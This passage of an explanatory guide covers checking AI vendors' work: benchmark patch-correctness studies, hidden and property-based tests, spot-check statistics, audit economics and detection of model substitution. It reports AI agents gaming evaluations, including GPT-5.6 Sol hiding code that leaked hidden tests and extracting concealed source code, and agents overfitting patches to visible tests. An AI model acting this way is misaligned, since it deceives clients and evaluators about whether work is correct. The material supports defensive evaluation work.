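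Running the code on more inputs is a better way to estimate how many passing patches are wrong. In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) took 877 patches that three agents had written and that had passed SWE-bench Verified. They first ran all of each project's tests, whereas the benchmark runs only the test files that the human developer had changed. This exposed 68 patches, or 7.8%, as wrong. They then had a model try to write tests on which the agent's patch and the human developer's behaved differently, and it succeeded for 260 patches.

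A difference isn't necessarily an error. Wang and his co-authors inspected 77 of the 260 patches and judged 22 wrong and 4 correct. They couldn't decide on the other 51, often because the bug report didn't make clear what the program should do. If the sample is representative, about 11% of all passing patches were wrong. If every undecided patch was wrong too, the share would be about 31%.

One of the wrong patches was for a mathematics library that reported imaginary coordinates when there were none. The agent stopped the false reports by switching off the check in the setting where the bug occurred, so the library then accepted coordinates there that actually were imaginary.

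Yu and colleagues tested a much larger set, 11,041 passing patches from the 30 highest-ranked agents at the end of 2025. Their additional tests rejected 2,184 (19.8%). They examined 100 of the rejected patches by hand and found that 47 contained wrong logic and 35 handled the main case but missed others. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which put it in fifth place. *SWE-Bench+* (2024) inspected 251 passing patches and classed 12.75% as incorrect fixes.

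Between a tenth and a fifth of passing patches from the agents of 2024 and 2025 were therefore probably wrong, and possibly more if most of the unclear cases were errors. METR's maintainers rejected about half of the passing patches they reviewed. The samples differ, but the comparison suggests that a good part of the patches they rejected contained working code that they didn't want for other reasons.

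### Tests that reject correct work

The benchmark's tests also reject some correct patches. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in the tests or description of 59.4%. OpenAI chose tasks that o3 had trouble solving, so this rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. But even if the other 362 tasks were flawless, about a sixth of the 500 would have such a flaw.

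In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required a particular implementation. One suite imported a function called "get_annotation", which the task description never mentions, so a working patch that used a different name failed immediately. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behavior that the task description didn't specify. One task described a single fault in a mathematical function, but its tests came from a human patch that had fixed three.

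A model could still pass such tests if its training data included the human solution. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce details of some tasks or their solutions from memory. The company stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended a harder one, SWE-bench Pro.

Five months later OpenAI withdrew that recommendation. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (July 2026) estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks. Investigating agents, with a researcher making the final decision, judged 200 of them broken, and a separate panel of engineers judged 249 broken. Most of the problems were again overly strict tests and incomplete descriptions, but some test suites checked so little that incomplete patches passed. The agents found this last problem in 4.1%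 of the benchmark's tasks and the engineers in 9.4%.

If graders reject good patches, METR could have overestimated the gap, because it counted every patch that failed the grader as unacceptable. It checked 31 failing patches for 27 issues and found only one issue where the grader had rejected valid work. Correcting for that rate hardly changed the result. The sample was small and not random, but the result is compatible with some tests being too strict, because the patches those tests reject may be wrong anyway.

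A client can make the same mistakes with its own tests. If the heat-pump firm's test calls a function by a name the order didn't mention, the vendor's correct work will fail. Even good tests can produce a false rejection. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) describes a case where an agent closed a security hole and, as instructed, added its own tests. The project's developer had changed the same test file, so the grader couldn't insert the developer's tests and recorded the patch as a failure. A client should record "the tests could not run" separately from "the tests failed", especially if payment depends on the result.

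### How much a pass should change the client's mind

Suppose that 60% of the patches a vendor delivers are correct. Correct patches pass the client's suite 96% of the time, and wrong ones pass 30% of the time. With these values in the earlier formula for accepted artifacts (*w* = 0.4, *a* = 0.3, *r* = 0.04), the share of passing patches that are correct is

0.6 × 0.96 / (0.6 × 0.96 + 0.4 × 0.30) = 0.576 / 0.696 ≈ 83%.

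Now suppose the agent can see the tests and works on each patch until it passes. The share of correct patches stays at 60%, but wrong ones now pass 90% of the time. The chance that a passing patch is correct falls to 0.576 / 0.936, or about 62%, so passing the tests is almost no evidence that a patch is correct.

| Of 1,000 patches | Agent doesn't work towards the tests | Agent works towards the tests |
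|---|---|---|
| Correct and pass | 576 | 576 |
| Wrong and pass | 120 | 360 |
| All that pass | 696 | 936 |
| Passing patches that are correct | 83% | 62% |
| Correct but fail | 24 | 24 |
| Wrong and fail | 280 | 40 |
| Failing patches that are correct | 8% | 38% |

The client sees only the total in the row for all passing patches, which rises from 696 to 936. A jump in a vendor's pass rate may mean that its agent writes more correct patches, or only that the agent has become better at passing the tests. Failing the tests also becomes weaker evidence that a patch is wrong, because most of the wrong patches that used to fail now pass.

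The numbers in this example are invented, but an experiment that Wu and colleagues review shows a similar effect. The experimenters gave two models 449 tasks with visible, generated tests. Among the first patches that passed these tests, 50 of 229 from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 58 of 176 from GPT-4o failed a hidden set of tests. After the models revised their patches using the visible test results, each had 22 more passing patches, but the number of passing patches that failed the hidden tests rose by 14 for Claude and 13 for GPT-4o. About a quarter of the original passing patches failed the hidden tests, compared with about 60% of the net gain.

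### Agents that satisfy the test instead of the task

An agent can overfit in this way without breaking any rule, by revising whatever code fails the tests. It can also attack the test itself. In June 2026, METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, cheated at a higher rate than any public model METR had run in the same test setup. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the evaluation or using a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted concealed source code that showed the expected answer.

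METR wanted to estimate the model's *time horizon*, the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, at which the model succeeds half the time. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR scored the cheating:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
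| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | more than 270 hours | outside the range METR considers reliable |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures robust. Discarding the attempts left it with no data on several of the long tasks that mattered most. It also notes that the wording of a task and the surrounding instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

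METR ran the model and could read its written reasoning, so it could at least look for cheating and choose how to score it. A client that sees only the artifact doesn't have that choice, because every cheat it misses counts as a success.

Benchmark operators also restrict what an agent can reach. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* explains that, for its own runs, Epoch cuts off the network and deletes each project's later history, which contains the human solution. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* reports that the revised benchmark gives a score of zero to runs flagged for consulting a source that contains the solution. A client can't impose such limits on a remote agent, which works on the vendor's machines, but it can keep its tests on its own machines.

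### Hidden tests

A client can send the vendor the bug report and a few examples, and hold back other tests until the patch arrives. For the web shop, the firm might show the vendor the order for two pumps and hold back an order for three, an order with a discount code and an order for spare parts. In the experiment with 449 tasks, 22% of one model's patches that passed the visible tests failed held-back tests of this kind, as did 33% of the other's.

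The tests stay hidden only as long as the client reveals nothing about them. If the client rejects a patch with the message "fails for three pumps", the next patch may contain a special rule for three pumps. Wu and colleagues point out that a test is no longer an independent check once its result has influenced a revision. A client that expects several rounds needs a new set of tests for the final round.

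GPT-5.6 Sol's trick with the intermediate submissions suggests that the client should also protect hidden tests from the patch being tested. To run these tests, the client has to run a stranger's code, which may be able to read the test files or interfere with the verdict. The client should run the patch on an isolated machine without network access, and use a separate program that the patch can't reach to compare the outputs with the expected ones.

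Hidden tests also check only the cases they contain. *Done, But Still Working* (2026) looked at 893 runs in which Qwen3.6-27B, a fairly small model, had passed a test it chose to run. In 52% of the runs, the model had chosen the file or module where the benchmark's hidden tests belong. Of the patches from those runs, 28% still failed the hidden tests.

### Rules that every input must obey

In *property-based testing*, the client states a rule and a program generates hundreds or thousands of inputs in search of one that breaks it. The firm could require that adding another pump to an order never changes the shipping charge. A patch with a special rule for two pumps would fail as soon as the generator tried three. The client doesn't have to work out the correct charge for each order, and the vendor can't prepare for particular inputs if the client generates them after delivery.

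The rule has to be strong enough to catch the bug. "The charge is never negative" isn't, because it holds for the broken shop too. Random inputs are also unlikely to trigger a hidden backdoor that activates only for one customer name.

There is little measured evidence on coding agents. The closest result that Wu and colleagues report is for Opad, a tool that generates inputs and applies two very general rules: the program must not crash and must not misuse memory. Opad rejected 321 of 427 patches that earlier repair programs had produced and researchers had labelled wrong. But when its developers built it into one of those repair programs, that program correctly repaired only one more bug, since rejecting a wrong patch doesn't produce a right one. Rejection is still useful to a client deciding whether to accept a delivery.

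### Comparing two programs

*Differential testing* runs two versions of a program on the same inputs and compares the results. Wang and colleagues found their 260 suspicious patches by comparing patches with the human fixes in this way. Of those, 215 had passed all of the developers' own tests. In an older study that Wu and colleagues describe, randomly generated tests of this kind exposed 274 of 381 patches already labelled wrong. They also produced 16 warnings about patches labelled correct, of which ten were due to mistakes in the labels and six were false alarms.

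A client that orders a fix has no correct version to compare it with, but the old program is a good reference for everything that should stay the same. The firm can replay last year's orders for a single pump through the old shop and the new one, and any difference in price needs an explanation. This would address a common kind of error. Of the 22 patches that Wang and colleagues judged definitely wrong, 11 fixed the reported problem but broke something unrelated. But the comparison can't show whether the new behaviour is right, and someone has to separate the intended changes from the accidental ones.

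### Testing the tests

*Mutation testing* evaluates the test suite rather than the patch. A tool deliberately introduces a small error into the program, such as giving free shipping to orders of more than ten pumps, and reruns the suite. If every test still passes, the suite misses that error, and the client can write a test to catch it.

Yu and colleagues had a model write additional tests for SWE-bench Verified, and these caught at least one wrong patch in 190 of the 500 tasks. Adding tests aimed at relevant lines of code that no test had yet executed raised the number to 198. Finally, the model invented wrong patches that passed the existing tests and wrote new tests to catch them, which raised the number to 251. Executing a line evidently catches few errors if no test checks what the line produces. The method cost about five dollars for each task in which the new tests caught a wrong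 patch, but it started from a known correct patch, which a client usually lacks. A client can still plant errors in the delivered code to see whether its own tests catch them.

Stricter tests can also reject correct patches. Yu and colleagues inspected their new tests by hand and found that in 53 of the 500 tasks, some tests required details specific to the human fix. They corrected or removed those tests before counting. Adding tests can never increase the number of patches that pass, so a higher rejection count doesn't by itself show that a suite has improved. In another experiment that Wu and colleagues cite, researchers used generated tests to filter patches. Only 47.8% of the patches that passed the filter were correct by the benchmark's standard, and the filter had rejected four-fifths of the correct ones.

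There is reason for caution when a vendor delivers its own tests with a patch. *SWEPatchTest* (2026) examined how well generated tests distinguish correct patches from incorrect ones in 619 tasks. Wu and colleagues report that the best configuration produced tests that failed on the broken program and passed on the human fix in 59% of the tasks. The tests also correctly classified every other patch in the sample in only 9% of the tasks. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) studied fixes that coding agents had made to slow programs, and found that the tests accompanying most of the accepted fixes also passed on the unfixed code. FrontierCode's graders check for this problem by running the agent's tests on the original program, where they must fail. The heat-pump firm can do the same in a few minutes, since it still has the old version of its shop.

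## How many results must be spot-checked, and what does that guarantee?

A computer can replay a year of orders through a web shop in minutes, but someone has to check the 200 figures in the heat-pump firm's market report against their sources, which takes almost seven hours at two minutes per figure. A *spot check*, a thorough check of a randomly chosen part of the work, takes less time. The number of checks needed depends on whether the firm wants to know how accurate the report is or only to make cheating unprofitable.

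### The chance of finding a wrong figure

Let *f* be the share of items that are wrong, and suppose the client draws items at random and recognises every wrong one. A single check misses the problem with probability 1 − *f*, and *n* independent checks all miss it with probability (1 − *f*)ⁿ. Therefore

chance of finding at least one wrong item = 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ.

If 2% of the items are wrong, 50 checks will find at least one of them 64% of the time. Raising that chance to 95% takes 149 checks.

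The formula is exact only if the client may draw the same item twice, and nearly exact if the list is very long. With 200 figures and no repeats, the client does a little better. Suppose four figures (2%) are wrong and the client checks 50. The first wrong figure is among the 150 unchecked ones with probability 150/200. If it is, the second is among the remaining 149 with probability 149/199, and so on. The chance of missing all four is

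150/200 × 149/199 × 148/198 × 147/197 ≈ 31%.

The client therefore finds at least one 69% of the time, and 105 checks are enough for 95%. Statisticians call this the *hypergeometric* case.

| Figures checked, out of 200 | 1 wrong | 4 wrong | 20 wrong | 80 wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5% | 19% | 66% | 99.5% |
| 50 | 25% | 69% | 99.8% | over 99.9% |
| 100 | 50% | 94% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

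If a vendor lets its model invent 80 of the figures, a twenty-minute check of ten will almost certainly catch it. But if only one figure is wrong, the chance of finding it is the share of the list that the client checks. With one fatal error among 1,000 items, 50 checks have a 5% chance of finding it, and a 95% chance requires 950 checks. Random sampling is therefore a poor defence when one error can do most of the damage.

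### What a clean sample rules out

The client doesn't know the fault rate *f*, but it can estimate an upper limit from its checks. If *n* checks find no faults, the client can reject any fault rate that would produce that result less than 5% of the time. The probability of finding no faults is (1 − *f*)ⁿ, which for small *f* is close to *e*^(−*fn*) and equals 5% when *fn* is about 3. The client can therefore say with 95% confidence that the fault rate is below about 3/*n*, which is known as the *rule of three*.

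Fifty clean checks put the error rate below about 6%, with 95% confidence. The exact calculation for a list of 200 gives a slightly lower limit of ten wrong figures, or 5%, all among the 150 that the client didn't check. The 95% is how often the method gives a correct limit, not the probability that this particular report is good, which also depends on how often the vendor delivers bad ones.

At the citation error rates researchers measured in 2025, a sample with no failures would be unusual. If 20 to 40 of the 200 citations don't support their figures, 50 checks will almost certainly find some of them, and the client will want to estimate the total. Six failures in 50 checks suggest about 24 in the whole report, but the true number could plausibly be anywhere from 12 to 45.

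Checkers also miss errors. If a checker notices a wrong figure with probability *s*, the formula becomes 1 − (1 − *fs*)ⁿ and the rule of three becomes 3/(*ns*). For a checker that catches 70% of wrong figures, the 149 checks in the first example rise to 213. This correction assumes that the checker is equally likely to miss any wrong figure. If it never notices that a price excludes tax, it will miss that error in every sample. A client can estimate *s* by planting wrong figures in the checker's list, but only for the kinds of error the client thinks to plant.

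### How to draw the sample

All these guarantees depend on how the client picks the figures to check. The client should pick them after delivery, using a random-number generator, from a copy that the vendor can no longer change. A person who picks "at random" will probably favour headline numbers and the tops of tables, and a vendor can predict that.

The client then has to compare each figure with a source that the remote agent didn't supply. An agent that invented a figure could also produce a "saved copy" of a page that contains it, so the client should open the publisher's own site. Sampling the figures in a report also can't reveal any figures that the agent left out.

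A client that knows which figures matter most can use *stratified sampling*, which means dividing the list into groups and sampling each separately. Suppose ten of the 200 figures largely determine whether the firm should enter the market. The client could check all ten and 40 of the other 190. This takes 50 checks, the same as the purely random draw, but is certain to include any error in a key figure. The chance of including a single error elsewhere falls only from 25% to 21%.

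*Risk-weighted sampling* draws each item with a probability that grows with the harm an error there could do. Financial auditors do this by drawing dollars instead of invoices, so a $10,000 invoice is 100 times as likely to be picked as a $100 one. To estimate the total number of errors, the client has to correct for the uneven sampling by, for example, counting an error as five if it came from a group in which one in five items was checked. Every group should have some chance of being checked, because a vendor that discovers a group is never checked can cheat there without being caught.

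### Accepting or rejecting a batch

Factories faced the same problem. In the 1920s, Harold Dodge and Harry Romig of Bell Telephone Laboratories developed *acceptance sampling*, a method for deciding how many items in a shipment to inspect and when to reject the whole shipment. A simple plan has a sample size and an *acceptance number*, the most faults the sample can contain before the buyer rejects the shipment.

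Suppose the firm later orders batches of 10,000 figures and considers 1% wrong tolerable but 6% unacceptable. If it checks 50 figures and accepts a batch only when all 50 are correct, it accepts a batch with 6% wrong less than 5% of the time, but it also rejects a batch with 1% wrong 39% of the time. If it checks 100 figures and allows up to two errors, it accepts the 6% batch about 6% of the time and rejects the 1% batch only 8% of the time. The extra 50 checks mainly benefit honest vendors and the firm itself, by making it less likely that good work is sent back.

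Dodge and Romig also considered what happens if the client checks every item in a rejected batch and corrects the errors. The average share of items left wrong then has an upper limit, whatever the vendor sends. With 50 checks and no faults allowed, a batch with fault rate *f* passes with probability (1 − *f*)⁵⁰, so the average share left wrong is about *f*(1 − *f*)⁵⁰. This is never more than 0.73%, which it reaches when *f* is about 2%. The average is lower for better batches because they contain fewer errors, and for worse ones because they usually fail and get corrected. The limit holds only on average over many batches, and the full checks add work.

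### When cheating stops paying

So far the number of wrong figures hasn't depended on the check. A vendor that expects a check can decide how much to cheat. Let *g* be what it gains from undetected cheating and *L* what it loses if the client catches it, both compared with honest work. If the chance of detection is *p*, cheating earns (1 − *p*)*g* − *pL* on average, so honesty pays when

*p* ≥ *g* / (*g* + *L*).

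If *L* is 19 times *g*, a 5% chance of detection is enough.

Suppose the firm pays $100 for the report, and inventing 80 figures saves the vendor $40. If the firm pays only after a successful check, a vendor that fails forfeits the $100 but keeps the $40 it saved, so *L* is $60 and the required chance of detection is 40%. Checking one randomly chosen figure gives exactly that chance. If the vendor also stands to lose a $700 deposit, *L* rises to $760 and the required chance falls to 5%. The firm could pick one report in eight at random and check one randomly chosen figure in it. The firm would learn almost nothing about the reports' accuracy, but a vendor that thinks only about average profit would have no reason to invent the 80 figures.

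*Repeated-Game Security for Restaking-Based Verifiable Inference* (2026) states an equivalent condition for companies that run AI models for others. The chance of an audit, times the amount of the company's deposit that a failed audit destroys, must be at least what the company saves by using a cheaper model. In the paper's setup, each penalty takes a fraction of the remaining deposit, so a company that only just met the condition no longer meets it after one penalty unless it tops up the deposit.

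That condition assumes an honest verifier and audits that never err, but honest mistakes are common in a market report. Let *r* be the chance that an honest vendor fails the check and *P* = *g* + *L* the full penalty. An honest vendor then loses *rP* on average. Honesty pays only if *p* − *r*, the difference between a cheat's chance of failing and an honest vendor's, is at least *g*/*P*.

If 10% of an honest vendor's figures are wrong, the vendor fails a one-figure check 10% of the time, while one that also invents 80 figures fails about 46% of the time. With the $800 penalty, the firm would have to audit one report in seven, and honest vendors would lose an average of about $11 per report, which they would presumably add to their price. An acceptance number helps here too. If the firm checks ten figures and penalises the vendor only when at least four are wrong, it catches about 75% of cheating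 vendors and wrongly penalises about 1.3% of honest ones. The firm then needs to audit only one report in fourteen, and an honest vendor's average loss falls below $1 per report.

### Will the client really audit?

Auditing costs the client money, so a client that believes its vendors are honest would rather not audit. But if vendors know that the client never audits, they can gain by cheating. Game theorists call this the *inspection game*. In its equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its behaviour alone, the client chooses at random whether to audit and the vendors choose at random whether to cheat.

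Suppose an audit costs the client $20 and always exposes cheating, and catching a cheat is worth $400. Auditing then pays for itself only if vendors cheat more than 5% of the time, so cheating settles at 5%, the cost of an audit divided by the value of a catch. The client audits with probability *g*/(*g* + *L*), where *g* is what a vendor gains from undetected cheating and *L* is what it loses if caught. At that rate, vendors are indifferent between honesty and cheating.

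One odd consequence is that a harsher penalty doesn't reduce cheating, because the client responds by auditing less. Cheaper audits do reduce cheating, and so does paying the penalty to the client, who then gains more from catching a cheat.

A client can do better by committing to an audit rate in advance. The contract could use a public lottery number, drawn the day after delivery, to determine whether an audit takes place and which figures it covers, so that the vendor can't predict the outcome and the client can't quietly skip the audit. An audit rate just above *g*/(*g* + *L*) then makes honesty the vendor's better choice every time. The client can also pay a third party in advance to do the audits. *TAO* (2025), a design for checking the output of neural networks, funds its random audits from a fee that every user pays.

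### Escrow, bonds and dispute periods

A threatened penalty works only if the vendor can pay it. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) identified 17 unofficial resellers of access to AI models. Individuals whose identities were unclear ran 15 of them, and four of the 17 had closed by the time of writing. A client would struggle to collect a penalty from such a vendor afterwards, so it needs to secure the money before work starts.

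With *escrow*, a third party holds the client's fee until the work passes. A *bond* is the vendor's own money, which it forfeits if the work fails. Both usually come with a *dispute period*, during which the client or others can challenge the result before anyone releases the money. *OVIG* (2026) combines these for vendors that train AI models for clients. The client's payment goes into escrow, the vendor posts a bond, and a committee checks randomly chosen stretches of the training. If they all pass, the vendor receives the payment and gets its bond back. If any fail, the vendor loses at least enough to cover the committee's fee.

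*EigenAI* (2026) adds frequent light audits, in which a few randomly chosen machines repeat a model's run but cannot impose a penalty. By the formula above, such an audit deters a provider only if a bad result leads to a loss some other way. In EigenAI, that loss would come from a full challenge, where a committee can take the provider's deposit if a large majority, such as two-thirds, agrees.

Honest vendors need protection as well. Tomašev and colleagues want contracts to include automated penalties, but also compensation for the vendor if the client cancels and a right to renegotiate when circumstances change. *VeriLLM* (2025) proposes that a provider pay a cost to contest a rejection and get back twice that amount if a larger group of verifiers overturns the verdict. Contesting is then worthwhile only for a provider that expects to win more than half the time. Honest providers should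 expect to, provided that enough of the verifiers are honest too.

These designs mostly deal with computations that someone can repeat and compare. Rerunning the agent can't settle a dispute about a market report, because a second honest run would produce a different report. The parties would need an arbitrator, who could easily cost more than the $100 fee. Bonds are also expensive for honest vendors, since a vendor with 1,000 reports in a 30-day dispute period would have $700,000 tied up. A vendor would also lose nothing for a fault discovered after that period.

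### Does a penalty on the vendor change the model?

Although the model produces the figures, the vendor pays the penalty, so the penalty can influence decisions that people at the vendor make, such as which model to use, how long it may search and whether anyone reviews the report. It therefore suits the case where a vendor knowingly uses a cheaper model to save money.

A penalty is less obviously useful when the model invents sources without the vendor's knowledge. The vendor can't decide to stop something it hasn't noticed, but a large enough *L* gives it a reason to look. It might start spot-checking its own reports, since that would cost less than failing the client's audits. There seems to be no published measurement of whether fining vendors reduces fabrication by their agents, so the deterrence formula is best read as a claim about how companies respond to penalties.

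### Audits for model substitution

Some of the most developed work on auditing AI services is about vendors that secretly run a cheaper model than the one they sell. Most of this work covers *APIs*, interfaces through which a customer's software sends prompts to a named model and receives its answers.

Zhang and colleagues tested 24 model offerings from three of the 17 resellers. They used a method called fingerprinting, in which they asked each model a set of questions and found the known model whose answers were most similar. Eleven of the 24 (46%) matched a different model from the one advertised, and another three deviated markedly from the official version. In a trial with known models, the method wrongly flagged 3% of honest cases and missed 5% of substitutions, so false alarms could explain perhaps one of the eleven. But some offerings matched a stronger model than the one advertised,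 such as GPT-5 in place of GPT-5-mini, which is hard to explain as cost-cutting. Zhang and colleagues say that a fingerprint supports a claim about the model without proving it.

A vendor can pass this test and still deliver poor answers. All three resellers' versions of Gemini-2.5-flash matched the right model, yet their accuracy on a set of medical exam questions was about 37%, compared with 84% for Google's own service. Zhang and colleagues couldn't establish why, and they caution that a pass in one period doesn't cover later requests.

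Subtler substitutions are harder to detect. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, studied *quantisation*, which saves computation by storing a model's numbers less precisely. Text classifiers trained to tell quantised models from the originals were right about half the time, no better than guessing. A statistical comparison of answers worked for some larger models, but fell to chance level when the provider sent only a fifth of the requests to the quantised version. A provider can also recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the genuine model, so test questions, like spot checks, have to be unpredictable. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) raises the same problem for any audit whose questions look unusual.

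*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) estimates what share of requests a provider diverts to a substitute model, and uses early answers to decide how many questions the test needs. Choosing the number this way reached the target accuracy on 87% of 30 model pairs, compared with 70% when the test always used three questions. *KBF* (2026) uses questions at the edge of what a model knows. It detected all 155 economically relevant substitutions and raised no false alarms in 16 honest cases. By the exact version of the rule of three, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 17%.

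Continuous monitoring can be cheap. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, sent the single letter "x" every hour to 189 model offerings and recorded the probabilities each model assigned to possible next words or word fragments. At GPT-4.1's prices, this would cost $0.14 a year per model, compared with $146 and $332 for two older methods. In just over four months, they found 37 suspected changes. None of the providers they asked confirmed one, and the method can't distinguish a switch to a cheaper model from a routine software update. It also requires access to the probabilities, which only 23% of the reachable offerings on a large marketplace provided.

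Audits can also check bills. Many providers charge by the *token*, a word or piece of a word, and a dishonest one can overstate the count. *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models* (2025) describes an audit that sends random prompts and keeps a running score of the evidence against the provider. The auditor can stop and accuse the provider as soon as the score passes 20, and the chance of ever accusing an honest provider is at most 5%. The heat-pump firm could check its figures one at a time in the same way.

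But the firm can't run most of the substitution tests itself, because a remote agent returns a report, not the model's direct answers to test questions. The firm would have to require the vendor to let an auditor test the model behind the agent.

### Random audits with proofs

*IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) combines spot checks with proof of which model produced an answer. The provider first commits to a particular model. With every answer, it returns a cryptographic commitment to the intermediate values from which the model chose its words. The auditor poses as an ordinary customer, reveals itself only after receiving an answer, and then demands proof of how closely those values match the promised model's.

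The formula for a checker that misses faults gives the number of audits needed. If the provider cheats on 10% of requests and the check exposes only 1% of the bad answers, each audit has a 0.1% chance of detecting cheating (*fs* = 0.001), and about 3,000 audits give a 95% chance of detecting it at least once. In the experiments, the check exposed between 1.3% and 10.3% of answers from quantised models and at least 42% of answers from smaller substitutes.

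To protect honest providers, Guo and colleagues allow up to three flagged answers in a day's 3,000 audits. This lowers the chance of catching the 10% cheat on a given day to roughly a third, but a provider that cheats for a month will almost certainly fail on at least one day. They estimate that the false-alarm rate is below 1 in 100,000, a figure they had to extrapolate with a statistical model because they had tested only a few thousand honest answers. By the rule of three, finding no false alarms in 3,000 honest answers shows only that the rate is below about 1 in 1,000.

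The system slows ordinary service by 1% or less, but each audited answer takes 400 to 900 times as long to verify as it took to produce. Running 3,000 audits adds negligible work for a company that serves billions of requests a day, but for a vendor with 10,000 requests a day, it would take at least 120 times as long as all its ordinary work. The prototype also verified answers in a sealed area of a processor, so it still relied on trusted hardware, though not on special graphics chips.

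Guo and colleagues justify the 10% threshold by arguing that a provider gains little from cheating less often than that. This is reasonable for a provider that wants to cut its computing bill, but it does not cover one that wants to mislead a particular customer. If the provider cheats on one request in 10,000 and the check exposes 1% of bad answers, an auditor needs about three million audits for a 95% chance of detecting the cheating.

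## Can another AI model do the checking?

A language model with web access might check all 200 figures in the heat-pump report in minutes, while a person would take hours. A client that is itself an agent will usually use such a model. Whether the model can replace a person depends on the share of wrong work it passes (*a* in the earlier formula for accepted artifacts) and the share of sound work it rejects (*r*).

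### Ways to set up the checker

The simplest method is to give a model the artifact and a *rubric*, a list of criteria, and ask for a score. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) warns that such scores can miss subtle differences between answers and may shift when the judge model changes. In *pairwise comparison*, the model sees two answers and picks the better one or declares a tie. This is often easier than scoring, but comparing every pair among 20 reports takes 190 comparisons, and a report can win a comparison even if both reports are bad.

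A *critic* searches for faults and lists them. The client can check a complaint such as "the source gives figure 140 in thousands, not millions" by opening one page, but a score of seven out of ten gives the client nothing to check.

A checker can also have tools. The survey *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) distinguishes judges that only read what the client supplies from evaluators that carry out explicit checks. For the market report, a checker with tools would rerun the script, open the cited sources and compare the numbers. Tools help less in deciding whether the country is worth entering.

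### Code reviewers miss most known defects

*CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) tested AI code reviewers on 174 pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code), each of which had introduced a defect that somebody later fixed. It tested four models, both with a single reading of the change and with repeated self-criticism, as well as Google's commercial reviewer, Gemini Code Assist. The best systems found about a third of the known defects, while Gemini Code Assist found 8.1%.

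Yet 78.0% of Gemini Code Assist's comments were useful, so a developer who judged it by its comments would think it was doing well. The other 22% are the closest the study comes to counting false alarms, but they don't show how often the tool rejected sound patches. *CR-Bench* (2026), an earlier version of the benchmark, describes the usual trade-off in which a cautious reviewer misses serious faults, while a thorough one makes so many comments that developers learn to ignore them, including those about serious faults.

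*Code Review Agent Benchmark* (2026) used a stricter test of whether a comment helps. A separate coding agent revised the code based on the reviewer's comments, and tests then showed whether the problem was fixed. Reviewers including Claude Code, Codex and Devin Review identified about 40% of the issues.

Ordinary faults may be easier to find than those in *CR-Bench-v2*, since every defect there had already got past whatever review the project did. However, Pereira and colleagues used a model to remove defects that it classified as undetectable from the code change. The two strongest models found nearly half of the high-severity defects when using self-criticism. OpenAI has released stronger models since GPT-5.2, the most capable one in the test, so the rates may now be higher.

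A reviewer that catches a third of wrong patches helps only a little. If 20% of the patches that pass the tests are wrong, and the reviewer never rejects a sound one, about 14% of the accepted patches are still wrong.

### Research reports and proofs

There seem to be no comparable measurements for commercial research reports. The closest come from scientific peer review. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed reviews of papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. Of the criticisms that only AI reviewers had raised, 81.8% were correct. Three AI reviewers together covered 83.0% of the parts of a paper that the human panel criticised, but made only 46.3% of the panel's specific criticisms. The panel's criticisms aren't a complete list of a paper's flaws either, since two human reviewers of the same paper overlapped in only 3.4% of their points.

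Surveys of authors and reviewers also suggest that AI reviews are useful but incomplete. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports that when a large AI conference tried them, 49.4% of respondents said the AI review had overlooked points that a human would probably have caught, and 14.0% disagreed. *Can AI Review Improve Paper Drafting?* (2026) reports that in trials at two other conferences, 35.4% of authors of theoretical papers found gaps that took more than an hour to fix. Neither figure measures the share of faults that the AI missed.

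Proofs allow a better measurement because experts can usually settle whether a proof is sound. *QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) had five models write proofs for 272 university-level problems. Human experts spent more than 1,000 hours grading the proofs from 0 to 1, and seven judge models graded them too. Four of the judges were clearly too generous, by up to 0.18 points on average for Claude Opus 4.5 and up to 0.36 for Llama 4 Maverick.

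Llama 4 Maverick passed 90.2% of the proofs, while the experts passed 67.7%. Even if it passed every proof the experts passed, it also passed 22.5 of the 32.3 in every hundred that they failed, so its false acceptance rate was at least about 70%. This is an old model and the worst case in the study, but a client that looked only at its pass rate would have concluded that the proofs were excellent.

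Judges do much better with a correct solution to compare against. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) found that, given a reference solution, the best cheap models agreed with human pass-or-fail grades about as well as the most capable models, at a tenth to a hundredth of the cost. In related work on judging without one, cheap models were about 10% less accurate. *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026), another proof benchmark, dropped smaller judges because they were too inaccurate or favoured particular models. A client ordering new work rarely has a reference solution.

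### Judges favour models that err as they do

Several studies have found that language models rate their own outputs more highly than those of other models. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) showed in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* that choosing a judge from a different company isn't enough to avoid this problem. They had nine models judge, without an answer key, whether other models' exam answers were right. They also measured how similar each model was to the judge, meaning how much more often the two gave the same answer, right or wrong, than their accuracies alone would produce.

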